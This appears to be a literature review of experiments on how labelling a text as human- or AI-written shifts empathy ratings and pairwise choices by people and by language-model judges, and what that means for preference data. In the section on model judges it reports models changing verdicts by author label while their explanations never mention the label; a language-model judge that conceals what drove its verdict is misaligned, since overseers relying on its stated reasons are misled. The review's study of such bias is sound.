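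Festor and colleagues found that the label stating who wrote a text affected ratings of its overall quality and also had a significant effect on ratings of its emotional empathy (p = 0.002). The real author made no significant difference to emotional empathy ratings. Yet their discussion states that the label mattered only for overall quality, and one passage attributes the higher emotional empathy scores to texts that people had really written. Their claim that the label did not cancel out the AI's advantage in overall quality is better supported.

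The first experiment also included a group who received no information about the author, which can help separate a penalty for AI from a bonus for humans. Averaged over all the ratings, texts without a label scored 0.03 points below texts labelled human and 0.11 points above those labelled AI. This suggests a penalty for AI, much as a low price hurt the wine in Schmidt's experiment more than a high price helped it. But the differences are small, and people may have assumed that unlabelled texts were human because the researchers had chosen texts that sounded human.

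### Why the estimates differ

Festor and colleagues tested whether the visibility of the label matters, and it may be part of the explanation. When they made the label more prominent, the average effect across their four ratings rose from about 0.14 to 0.24. But each estimate has a margin of error of well over 0.1, so the rise could be due to chance. Reis and colleagues made the label less prominent, using symbols to show the author in their first study and only text in their second, and found a penalty in both.

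Participants may also have noticed the label without believing it. Earlier readers had given the AI's break-up advice an average of 4.40 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely human-written", so participants who saw it under a picture of a robot might have doubted that an AI wrote it. Such doubt would weaken the label's effect.

Festor and colleagues suggest that their scales may be to blame, because they measured each kind of empathy with a single question. A single question is a noisy measure, and noise makes d smaller. If a share R of the variation in ratings is real and the rest is random error, then

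observed d = true d × √R

With R at 0.6, a true effect of 0.30 would appear as 0.23. But the same reduction would apply to many of the other experiments. Reis and colleagues also measured empathy with one question, and the main results of Zhao and of the first study by Rubin and colleagues come from one general question.

The results differ more clearly when the experiments are grouped by who gave the ratings. The table leaves out Ruben and colleagues, who give no comparable figure, and Li and Shih, whose main question was about controlling anger.

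| Experiment | Who rated the text | What they rated | Author-label effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Recipients | Feeling heard | 0.49 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Recipients | Empathy | 0.34 |
| Zhao | Recipients | Empathy | 0.47 |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | Third parties | Empathy | 0.27 |
| Reis and colleagues, second study | Third parties | Empathy | At least 0.21 |
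| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Third parties | Average of three kinds of empathy | 0.13 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Third parties | Average of three kinds of empathy | 0.23 |

The average, weighted by number of participants, is about 0.4 for recipients, 0.2 for third parties and 0.3 overall. These figures are rough because the experiments measured different things and some participants rated several texts. The difference between recipients and third parties is plausible, since someone who has just described a painful experience has more reason to care who is answering. But the two groups also read different kinds of text under different labels, which could also explain the difference. None of these experiments tested this properly by having recipients and third parties rate the same replies with the same author labels.

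In the medical experiments, a lower rating for a chatbot could also reflect doubts about its medical knowledge, because a "physician" is both a human and an expert. The other ratings suggest that this happened. Reis and colleagues found that the AI label lowered ratings of reliability as much as ratings of empathy, and in the experiment by Ruben and colleagues it lowered trust ratings by 0.36 points, slightly more than empathy ratings.

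Expertise cannot fully explain the effect, because the effect also appears without it. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues, the supposed human was another participant, and the penalty was at least as large. Li and Shih described both the human and the AI as experts and still found a penalty. Zehnle and colleagues found no average penalty in consumer research when the human was not an expert, so emotional support may be an exception.

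### Dropping people who forgot the label

Many researchers ask participants at the end who wrote the text and exclude those who answer incorrectly, since people who missed the label can't react to it. But random assignment makes groups comparable only while everyone stays in them. If the memory check removes different kinds of people from each group, the remaining groups can give different ratings even if the label had no effect.

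Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept the 1,454 who passed an attention check, summarised the patient's question accurately and correctly named the stated author. Of those kept, 978 had been told the author was a physician and 476 that it was a chatbot. If the two sets of groups started out equal in size, the checks removed about 21% of the people in the physician groups and 62% of those in the chatbot groups.

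The instructions may explain the imbalance. They told everyone that the question came from AskDocs, a forum for medical questions, so a participant who missed the author label would probably guess that a physician had answered. That guess would be wrong only in the chatbot groups, so the check would remove careless readers only from those groups.

These exclusions could produce a gap in ratings even if the label had no effect. Suppose half of all participants are careful readers who rate the answers 3.0 on average, and half are careless readers who rate them 3.5. If no one is excluded from the physician group but all the careless readers are excluded from the chatbot group, the averages are 3.25 and 3.0. The 0.25-point gap and two-to-one difference in group size are close to what Ruben and colleagues found. If careless readers instead gave lower ratings than careful ones, the same exclusions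 would hide part of a real effect. The published averages don't show which of these happened.

The text itself could also have led participants to fail the check, though this probably had little influence here. Someone who finds an answer warm may conclude that a human wrote it, and excluding that person removes a high rating from the chatbot group. But after exclusions, the chatbot groups still had 246 people who had read ChatGPT's answers and 230 who had read the physicians', so the number of exclusions hardly depended on the text.

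By design, Li and Shih excluded participants for disbelieving the human label but not for disbelieving the AI label. They dropped 87 people who did not believe that Emily Carter was human, and recruited 161 extra people for the human groups to make up for the losses they expected. Participants who saw through the deception may well have found the conversation mechanical and unhelpful, in which case removing them made the "human" look better.

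The exclusions may have exaggerated the effect, but they can't have created all of it. Across both versions of the chatbot, the average rating was about 4.16 in the human groups and 3.64 in the AI groups, a gap of 0.53. If all 87 excluded people had given the lowest possible rating of 1, the human average would have been 3.78, leaving a gap of 0.14. If they had rated the conversation as the AI groups did, the gap would have been 0.46.

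In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, 288 of 931 people failed the memory check. The final groups contained 268 people with the AI label, 218 with the human label and 155 with no label, so people here remembered the AI label best. In the second experiment, the groups were almost equal, at 255 and 245. The second experiment is therefore more trustworthy, and its label was also clearer.

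The safest approach is to analyse everyone in the group to which they were assigned, including those who forgot the label. This keeps the groups comparable but makes the effect look smaller. If 30% of people miss the label, an effect of 0.30 among the rest would appear as about 0.21. The first study by Reis and colleagues came close to this, excluding only the 3.7% of participants who did not finish. It still found an effect of 0.27, which is strong evidence that exclusions do not explain the lower ratings for the AI label.

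### How the penalty compares with the AI's advantage

Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, call the source effect and the author-label effect "dueling effects" because the first favours AI and the second counts against it. The review covers 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching* column. Most of the studies described situations in which someone needed support and had separate raters judge the replies.

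A short companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, pools recent studies of both effects. When readers know who wrote each reply, the larger effect determines whether the AI reply still scores higher than the human one.

In the study by Ruben and colleagues, the AI's advantage was larger than the penalty for the AI label. Participants rated correctly labelled chatbot answers 3.30 and correctly labelled physician answers 2.58. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the two effects cancelled out. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, the AI had no advantage in emotional empathy, so only the penalty remained, and correctly labelled human advice scored 3.44 compared with 3.05 for correctly labelled AI advice.

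The source effect also depends on which human writers the AI is compared with. Ruben and colleagues took their answers from an earlier study by Ayers and colleagues. According to the systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, clinicians in that study who did not know who wrote each answer rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. But the physicians were volunteers writing anonymously to strangers, and Ruben and colleagues warn that the physicians probably write differently to their own patients. The author-label effect doesn't have this problem, because it compares ratings of the same text under different labels.

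High empathy ratings also don't show whose empathy people would choose. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people rated AI empathy higher but still chose to receive empathy from humans.

### Empathy as a signal

Anat Perry, who worked on both the Rubin studies and the Ong review, proposed in 2026 that empathy is a signal of where one stands with another person. Someone who messages a friend about a bad day learns something from the reply about both the day and the friendship. The same words from a chatbot can help them understand the day, but can't show them where they stand with a friend.

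Empathy is informative partly because the person offering it gives something up. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* explains that human empathy takes time, attention and emotional energy, so a friend who offers it is choosing to devote these to someone. A chatbot gives up nothing by replying. Ong adds that empathy builds relationships people can rely on for help later.

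This account explains several of the results. The AI label should matter most for shared feeling, care and connection, which depend on the writer, and least for whether a reply summarises the problem correctly, as Rubin and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both found. Readers should also value a human reply less when they suspect AI help, because the writer may have put less into it.

Other results fit a simpler explanation, that people distrust AI in general. According to APS Observer, the causes Ong and colleagues suggest include mistrust of machines and the feeling that an AI is being deceptive when it claims to care. General distrust would explain why the AI label also makes medical advice seem less reliable, even though such advice has little to do with relationships. It does not explain why people found the advice just as easy to understand, or why the penalty nearly disappeared for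 replies that focused on understanding emotions. Both causes probably contribute, with distrust mattering more for medical advice and the relationship more for personal troubles.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to an earlier article by Perry, argues that the value of empathy does not depend only on what the recipient thinks of the person offering it. A parent's empathy, for example, is valuable even if the child doesn't recognise it. This is a fair point about whether AI support can do people good, but ratings measure perceived empathy, which the recipient's beliefs clearly affect.

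If empathy is a signal about a relationship, the author should matter less to a third-party rater, who learns nothing from the reply about how anyone regards them. The smaller effects among third parties are consistent with this. Third parties may still show some effect because they imagine themselves as the recipient, which Ruben and colleagues asked their participants to do.

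## Does naming the author change which of two texts a person or a model picks?

Naming the author often changes which text people pick. True author labels reduced how often people chose the AI's text by amounts ranging from under 3 to about 16 percentage points, and the choices of language models acting as judges can shift more. This matters because reward models mostly learn from choices between two replies, while most empathy experiments collect a score for one text at a time.

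None of the experiments in which people chose between labelled texts measured empathy. Participants chose the text that was easier to read, fitted a style better or answered a question better. The closest study, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), looked at how people choose whether to turn to a human or an AI for support, which is weak evidence of which of two replies a rater would prefer.

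The rating experiments do give a rough prediction. Suppose two replies are equally good, opinions of each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and each rater picks whichever reply seems better. If the AI label lowers opinions by d standard deviations, the share of raters who pick the reply labelled human is

share = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The √2 is there because a comparison contains the noise of two opinions. The average effect among third-party raters of empathy was about 0.2, which gives a share of 56%. Swapping the two author labels would then move a reply's share from 44% to 56%, a shift of about 11 points. An effect of 0.3 would give a shift of 17 points.

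The author label's effect on real choices could be larger or smaller than this. A harsh rater is harsh on both replies, so that source of noise cancels out when the two are compared, which makes the label matter more. The label matters less when one reply is clearly better, because few raters are close to switching their choice.

### People who choose between a human text and an AI text

For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same story 99 times, each time in a different style. In the story, a man gets on a bus, argues with another passenger, and later hears a friend's advice about his coat. To get a competing version of each passage, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version in the book and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction.

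Then 556 people each read five pairs of passages and picked the one in each pair that better matched the named style. One group saw no author labels. A second saw each passage correctly labeled as by Queneau and his translator or by GPT-4, and a third saw those labels swapped. People picked GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The difference between true and swapped labels is 13.7 points, close to the 11 points that the empathy ratings would predict.

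Swapping the labels changed the gap between the two passages' Bradley-Terry scores by about 0.56. The swap takes the human label's advantage from one passage and gives it to the other, so the advantage over the AI label is half that change, or about 0.28. The scores of the two replies to the grieving user were 0.8 apart.

Some of the 13.7 points may be due to Queneau's fame. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored"), but only on language models. People took about 90 seconds to decide with labels and 116 without them, so they may have used the author's name as a shortcut.

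Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found a much larger effect with no famous authors. In three tasks, people chose the more readable version of a Wikipedia article's opening (the original or an AI's rephrasing), the better of two summaries of a news article, and the more convincing of two persuasive texts. The AI texts came from versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama.

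The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who lived in Australia, Canada, the UK or the US. Three workers judged each pair, and each gave one point to the text they chose. A text's score is its average number of points, so 1.8 out of 3 means that 60% of workers chose it. There were 600 pairs for each combination of task and labelling condition, and 16,200 choices in total.

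Here are the results of both experiments, as the share of people who chose the AI's text:

| Experiment | No author labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin, style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
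| Zhu and colleagues, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

The preference of "over 30%" that Zhu and colleagues report for texts labelled human is a relative increase. In the rephrasing task, the human text's share rose from 48.8% with no labels to 64.8% with true ones, an increase of 16 percentage points, or about a third. For persuasion they report a rise of 26.1%, but calculating it from their reported shares gives 30.3%.

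The effect is more than twice as large as the one Haverals and Martin found. Some workers may have barely read the texts and gone by the "Human Generated" label because it was easier. Zhu and colleagues accepted anyone with an approval rate above 80% and threw out only answers that took less than 20 seconds. But the median worker took three to four minutes, so most of them probably did read. The texts may also explain the difference, because a Wikipedia paragraph and its rephrasing are much more alike than Queneau's and GPT-4's versions of a story. That left workers with less besides the label to base their choice on.

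The workers who saw no labels had to guess which text was human before saying which they preferred. About half guessed wrong on rephrasing and persuasion, and 43% guessed wrong on summaries. Their guesses were still related to their preferences (p < 0.00001), although Zhu and colleagues do not report the direction. Workers may have preferred the text they took to be human, or they may have assumed that the better text must be human. Hiding the author does not stop a rater from forming a belief about the author, and asking for a guess first may have strengthened the link between that belief and the rater's preference.

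A third experiment found that naming the author had almost no effect on which answer people picked. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) took 25 questions from the websites Quora and Stack Overflow, such as what started the Second World War. They paired a person's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. The 846 participants, paid through the survey site Prolific, made 3,206 choices. Some participants, chosen at random, could see who had written each answer.

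People still preferred the AI's answers when they knew who wrote them, although the title of Parshakov and colleagues' paper suggests that this preference disappears. Seeing author labels raised the log-odds of choosing the human answer by 0.109, which is equivalent to less than 3 percentage points, and even that may be chance. The researchers calculated their margins of error by grouping participants by gender, which leaves too few groups for a reliable estimate. If about half of the choices came with author labels, an ordinary calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.07, and an effect of 0.109 would then not be significant.

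The AI's answers were also longer, averaging 1,854 to 2,265 characters compared with 1,515 for the human ones. If many people preferred the AI's answers for their detail, few would have been undecided enough for an author label to change their choice.

### Rankings built from separate scores

An author label can also change which of two texts gets the higher rating when people rate each text separately. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 407 essays and stories. Some writers had worked alone, some had used ChatGPT to edit their drafts, and some had ChatGPT write the first draft. Then 786 other people rated six pieces each, from one to five stars. About half of them learned how the writer had used AI, and each of these raters saw only pieces produced in the same way.

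Raters gave both essays and stories lower ratings on average when they knew that ChatGPT had drafted them. Li and colleagues then ranked the pieces by average rating. Among the top 10% and top 20% of essays, the share drafted by ChatGPT fell significantly when raters knew of its role. The ranking of stories hardly changed.

A penalty on scores therefore does not always change the ranking. Li and colleagues suggest that stories kept their places because raters also marked down the ones that ChatGPT had only edited, so both kinds of AI-assisted story fell together. This doesn't explain why stories written without AI did not rise above them. The top tenth contained only about 20 stories, each with around six ratings per condition, so noise could easily hide a modest change.

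The drop for ChatGPT's drafts came mostly from raters who were unfamiliar with ChatGPT. They took off 0.39 stars for essays and 0.28 for stories. Disclosure also made raters disagree more about the same essay, as one would expect if only some people mind AI.

Each informed rater in this study saw only one kind of writing, which may have weakened the effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Similarly, Zehnle and colleagues found that the penalty was about twice as large when the same people judged both an AI and a human. But the penalty doesn't always require a mixture, since participants in several empathy experiments saw a single author label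 and still penalised AI.

### Language models as judges

Developers now get many of their preference judgments from language models, so it matters whether author labels affect these models' choices too. Haverals and Martin gave 13 models the same pairs of passages as their human participants. The models picked GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time with no labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The 34.3-point difference between true and swapped labels is two and a half times the difference for the human participants.

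Each of the 13 models shifted more than people did on average. Their shift was about as large when the labels were plain and when they credited the AI passage to "an award-winning AI". Queneau's reputation therefore can't explain the models' behaviour, though it may explain some of the people's.

In a second study, 14 models wrote their own versions of the 30 styles, and each model judged every version, including its own, against Queneau's. The shift was 25.8 points over 17,596 choices, so GPT-4's writing was not the cause. The shift ranged from −6.7 to 70 points across combinations of judge and writer.

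The models, unlike the human participants, also had to explain their choices. Haverals and Martin therefore had 5,846 cases in which a model explained its choice between the same two passages twice, once with true labels and once with swapped ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of these cases. The net shift towards the passage labelled as human was about 26 points, so roughly nine in ten of the changes must have gone in that direction.

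The explanations changed along with the choices. One exercise retells the story in Cockney, the dialect of working-class London. The human version is hard to read because it spells out the accent so heavily, while GPT-4's uses ordinary spelling with words like "geezer". With true labels, one model praised the human version's "extensive phonetic representation". With the labels swapped, another called the same version "nearly incomprehensible". The models chose GPT-4's passage 9 times out of 39 with true labels and 35 times out of 39 with swapped labels. On the science fiction exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words when they were labeled as his and dismissed them as excessive when they were labeled as GPT-4's.

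Haverals and Martin found that when a model discussed whether a passage followed the rules of the style in both of its explanations, the argument favored a different passage in each 30% of the time. Arguments about vocabulary and genre switched about as often, but arguments about clarity switched only 9% of the time. Naming a different author can change whether an unusual spelling seems authentic or overdone, but it doesn't make a clear sentence unclear.

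These explanations are weak evidence of how the models reached their verdicts, because each model chose first and explained afterwards. But reading a judge's reasons is a poor way to catch the bias, since they sound like ordinary literary criticism. In two related papers, *The Silent Judge* (2025) and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), model judges most preferred answers labelled as human, then answers labelled as coming from a language model, then answers of unknown origin, but their explanations almost never mentioned the author.

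In the earlier of these papers, one answer was labeled "human" and the other's origin was marked unknown. Switching the labels changed GPT-4o's choices by 7 points for answers to factual questions and 14 points for creative writing. The label "expert" had a larger effect on factual questions, at 18 points. Empathetic replies are probably closer to creative writing than to factual answers.

Haverals and Martin suggest that language models learned their bias against AI writing from human text and from the preference data used to train them. If they are right about the preference data, beliefs about who wrote a text have already affected training. But they did not compare models before and after preference training, which would be the obvious test. Models process the label along with the rest of their input, while some people may have ignored it, as participants in the first experiment by Festor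 and colleagues seem to have done. This may partly explain why people showed a smaller effect than models.

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that language models tend to favour text written by language models when they have no information about the author. Labelling text as written by a language model has the opposite effect, and the same contrast appears in people's ratings of empathy.

### Labels that name a particular model

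When AI wrote both texts, an author label can still distinguish them by naming the model. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten short blog posts and then judge all 30. The models saw the posts with no author names, the true names, or one of two sets of false names.

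Posts did better under Claude's name and worse under Gemini's, regardless of which model wrote them. Claude chose its own post as the best 46.7% of the time when posts had no names, 60% when they had true names, and 18.5% when its own carried Gemini's name. False names often reversed the ranking of the three models.

The judges also scored each post separately for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The false names shifted votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but these scores by at most 12 points out of 100. This is the most direct comparison of choices and scores, and it suggests that choices are more sensitive to author labels. But votes and scores measure different things, and when two posts are nearly equal, a drop of a few points is enough to lose every vote. The exact numbers also deserve little weight because there were only ten titles and three judges.

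A model's reputation may influence a judge that sees its name, and for one of the judges that name is also its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of reputation from the effect of self-labelling by leaving names out. They told ten models either that an item was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model". The items were sets of 20 story ingredients that the models had picked from a common list of 200, so the judges had no writing style to recognise.

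Without author labels, the judges' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once Chae and colleagues controlled for the selections' quality and removed two judges whose scores varied little (at least 81% fell on two neighbouring values). With labels, a selection scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when it was labelled as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true. Most judges both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's.

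The effect was smaller for research proposals, at about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Judges rated proposals attributed to them as more novel but slightly less feasible.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked it. When the names were revealed for 200 of the questions, this gap fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions.

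They conclude that self-preference comes mainly from the text, for example from a familiar style. This fits the results on story ingredients, where there was no style to recognise and blind self-preference vanished. It is less clear why the names did not add to the effect, but one possible reason is that a model may fail to identify its own name, especially a recent version number, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous.

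The small change in self-preference also does not show that names had little effect on the rankings, because Ansari and colleagues measured how far a judge's ranking of its own answer differed from the other judges' ranking of it. If all eight judges had moved Claude's answers up one place because they saw its name, this measure would not have changed. Saraf and colleagues found this kind of shared reaction to a name.

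### Why people were more biased than models in one experiment

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that naming the author had a strong effect on people and almost no effect on models. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a custom must be right because it is old. Each person saw either the same author label on every comment or no label.

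People gave comments with sound arguments similar ratings under every author label. Comments with a fallacy scored 2.53 out of 5 when people thought an AI had written them, 2.40 with no label, and 3.35 when people thought a human had. The human label made people more forgiving of bad arguments, but the AI label didn't lower ratings compared with no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and their ratings did not differ reliably between any two author labels.

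Model age is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, although the models in this experiment were newer than most of those Haverals and Martin tested. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, had 1,970 people and two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, rate one news article. A notice that the writer had used AI tools lowered the models' ratings by 0.11 and 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, and the people's by less than 0.15. The penalty can therefore be small in older models too, at least when they rate one text and the notice mentions only assistance.

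A more likely reason is the form of the task. Nahar and colleagues showed judges one comment at a time, while Haverals and Martin had theirs choose between two passages with opposite labels. A model that would score both passages about the same still has to pick one, and the author label can determine which. In a rating, the same slight bias might not change the score by a point.

The effect of naming the author also depends on what is being judged. A judge can find a fallacy in the text, but whether an imitation of Cockney is good is a matter of taste. The ten judges of story ingredients were recent models that scored one item at a time, like those in the fallacy experiment, but their task had no right answer and their scores moved by 0.43 points. Judges also can't tell from the text alone how much to trust it, and Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, found that both people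 and model judges trusted the same text more when it was labelled as human-written.

One of the exercises from Queneau complicates this explanation. It bans the letter "e", a rule that people can easily check, and GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The models still chose that version more often when it was labeled as human, 23 times out of 36 compared with 11 out of 38. People chose it less often with the human label, 6 times out of 33 compared with 12 out of 31 with the true label. Language models are bad at counting letters, so they may not have been able to check the rule. People can spot a stray "e" more easily than a faulty argument, which may be why they resisted the label here but not in the fallacy experiment.

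If this explanation is right, an author label should sway a judge most when two texts have different labels and nothing in the texts determines which one to pick. Nothing in the texts determines which of two replies is more empathic, but the judge must also believe that the replies have different authors.

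## What do paid raters know about who wrote the text, and does it show in preference data?

Paid raters mostly compare two AI replies, and they usually know this or could easily guess it. They therefore have little reason to think the replies have different authors, which is when author labels should matter most. Beliefs about authorship might explain a few patterns in preference data, but each pattern has other plausible explanations.

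No researchers appear to have published an experiment in which they randomly told working annotators that either a person or an AI wrote the replies, then asked which reply was more empathic. All the evidence is therefore indirect.

The driving study by Dandekar and colleagues comes closest, because it randomised a belief and then collected preferences. They told participants that their choices would help improve a self-driving car. One group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then chose between a faster drive and a more cautious one in 15 pairs of clips. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about two times in three, ignoring ties.

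Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also covered only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the choices they felt extremely confident about. Still, one short video changed choices that people thought would train a machine. A belief about authorship might do the same, although knowing that a car tends to crash is a much better reason to prefer the cautious clip than knowing that an AI wrote a reply is to prefer a different one.

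### What raters were told

The datasets can be sorted by whether the rater believes that both replies in a pair have the same kind of author, usually AI (a same-source pair), or that a person wrote one and an AI wrote the other (a mixed pair). In a same-source pair, a lower opinion of AI-written text may cancel out when the rater compares the replies, because it applies to both.

Five older collections set the pattern for later ones. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. Language models wrote some of the summaries and the people who had written the posts wrote others, so some pairs compared a person's summary with a model's. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked several model outputs for each request. The contractors also wrote example answers for the model to imitate, so they almost certainly knew they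 were training an AI. In the same year, crowdworkers for Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data chatted with an AI and chose between two replies at each step.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses Reddit upvotes, not paid raters, to decide which of two comments people preferred. The voters would have assumed other people wrote the comments, since AI-written ones were still rare. In Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, visitors talk to two unnamed models and vote for one before they see the names.

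More recent collections also tend to compare one AI response with another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains responses from two different models to each prompt, and three to five people judged each pair. Huang and colleagues' emotional-support pairs also consist of two model replies. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), another emotional-support project, used GPT-5-chat instead of people to judge the pairs. *HEART* (2026) is an exception because it compares replies by people with replies by 16 models, but it is an emotional-support benchmark, not a training set.

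| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | What raters knew | Same-source or mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues' summaries (2020) | Models and Reddit posters | Saw two summaries with no author named | Some set a person against a model; raters' beliefs unknown |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Models | Saw outputs with no model named, while helping to train an AI | Probably same-source (AI) |
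| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022) | Models | Were chatting with an AI | Same-source (AI) |
| Stanford Human Preferences (2022) | Reddit users | Were reading a public forum | Same-source (human) |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Models | Were chatting with two AIs, with names hidden until the vote | Same-source (AI) |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Models | Judged the last turn of an "assistant" | Probably same-source (AI) |
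| Huang and colleagues | Models | Saw anonymous replies | Probably same-source (AI) |
| *ESCRAG-R1* | Models | No human raters; GPT-5-chat judged | Both replies by AI |
| *HEART* | People and models | Heard only of a "seeker" and a "supporter" | Some set a person against a model; raters' beliefs unknown |

Researchers call several of these comparisons blind or anonymous, which can mean hiding which model wrote a reply or hiding that a model wrote it at all. Huang and colleagues hid the models' names, so a rater could not favour GPT-5 because of its reputation. That does not hide that a model wrote the reply, especially when the earlier turns come from a conversation with a chatbot. The *HEART* researchers hid more by telling raters they would see a dialogue between a seeker and a supporter, and asking which final message best continued it in a natural and empathic way.

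When *HEART* raters compared a person's reply with a model's, they chose the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, they chose the model's reply 57% of the time. Some raters may have guessed, possibly wrongly, which reply came from a machine. The benchmark also has language models judge whether each reply sounds like something a thoughtful human might say, and eight of the 16 models scored higher on this than the best human writer. If raters had the same impression, any penalty for seeming artificial would have counted against the people's replies.

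Leaving out the author's name doesn't make raters neutral. Nahar and colleagues asked participants which kinds of author they preferred for comments on the news. People ranked human authors highly, with or without AI help, and ranked comments with no stated author last. Some described an undisclosed author as suspicious. The question was about authors in general, and people may feel less strongly when judging an actual comment.

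There appears to be no published figure for how much preference labelling people still do. In some projects they do none. GPT-5-chat judged all 3,667 pairs in *ESCRAG-R1*, taking the viewpoints of a client, a counsellor and an outside judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used to train Tülu 3, an open model, and that AI judges are doing a growing share of the work.

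In other projects, annotators use AI to help them choose. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), they could consult search engines and leading language models. Their labels improved the reward model's score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. With this help, a "human" preference label may partly record an AI's opinion.

### Do raters prefer what they take to be human?

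Most preference datasets don't record who raters thought wrote each reply. A few studies do record this, and they find some evidence that raters' guesses are correlated with their preferences.

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators compared human and machine texts in several languages without being told which was which. They tended to prefer the human text when they could clearly identify it, and the machine text when they could not. On Russian news, for example, one annotator identified every text correctly and favoured the human ones, while two less accurate annotators preferred the machine texts. The researchers suggest that people have a social bias towards writing by their peers.

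Text quality could produce the same pattern. Readers will easily identify a clumsy machine-written article and will also like it less. A reader who is good at spotting machine text may also be more bothered by its flaws. The analysis across six of the datasets involved only ten annotators, too few to separate these explanations.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) uses a more informative design. It showed 100 university students pairs of answers to online questions, one from a real user and one from an AI. For each pair, the students said which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would rather like or endorse. Because the study recorded both judgements, researchers can check which answer students preferred when they guessed wrong. If they preferred the one they mistook for the real user's, the real user's skill can't be the reason. However, students made both judgements on the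 same page, so the first may have influenced the second.

Annotators' attitudes to AI can also affect their work, even when the task has a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked figures that an AI had suggested for tables of emissions data. Those who viewed AI more favourably left more of its mistakes uncorrected, and the half who viewed it less favourably were more accurate overall. More than half of the annotators did not complete the attitude survey, and people who like AI may differ in other ways. Still, this evidence comes from annotation work itself, and it suggests that annotators' opinions of AI influence their judgements, an influence that empathy ratings have no correct answer to limit.

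### Do people prefer models that sound less human?

Raters who know that they are judging a machine might mark it down for pretending to be a person. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, looked for a preference of this kind in data that other researchers had already collected. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how human-like a text sounds. The measure compares how probable the text is after "he said" or "she said" with how probable it is after "it said":

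human-likeness = ln [P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said")]

A greeting such as "Hello!" gets a positive score because people say it more often than things do. Computer code gets a negative one.

In all five preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues analyzed, the winning responses sounded less human on average than the losing ones. The gap was largest in PRISM, for which 1,500 people in 75 countries compared replies from more than 20 language models. Even there, the preferred replies were only about 4% less human-like. Among replies to greetings, the preferred ones sounded more human, but that difference was not significant.

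In some pairs, a reply that would be good from a person fails because a machine wrote it. When a Chatbot Arena user asked "how old are you?", one model answered that it was 30 years old, and another answered that it was an AI and had no physical form. The user preferred the second answer.

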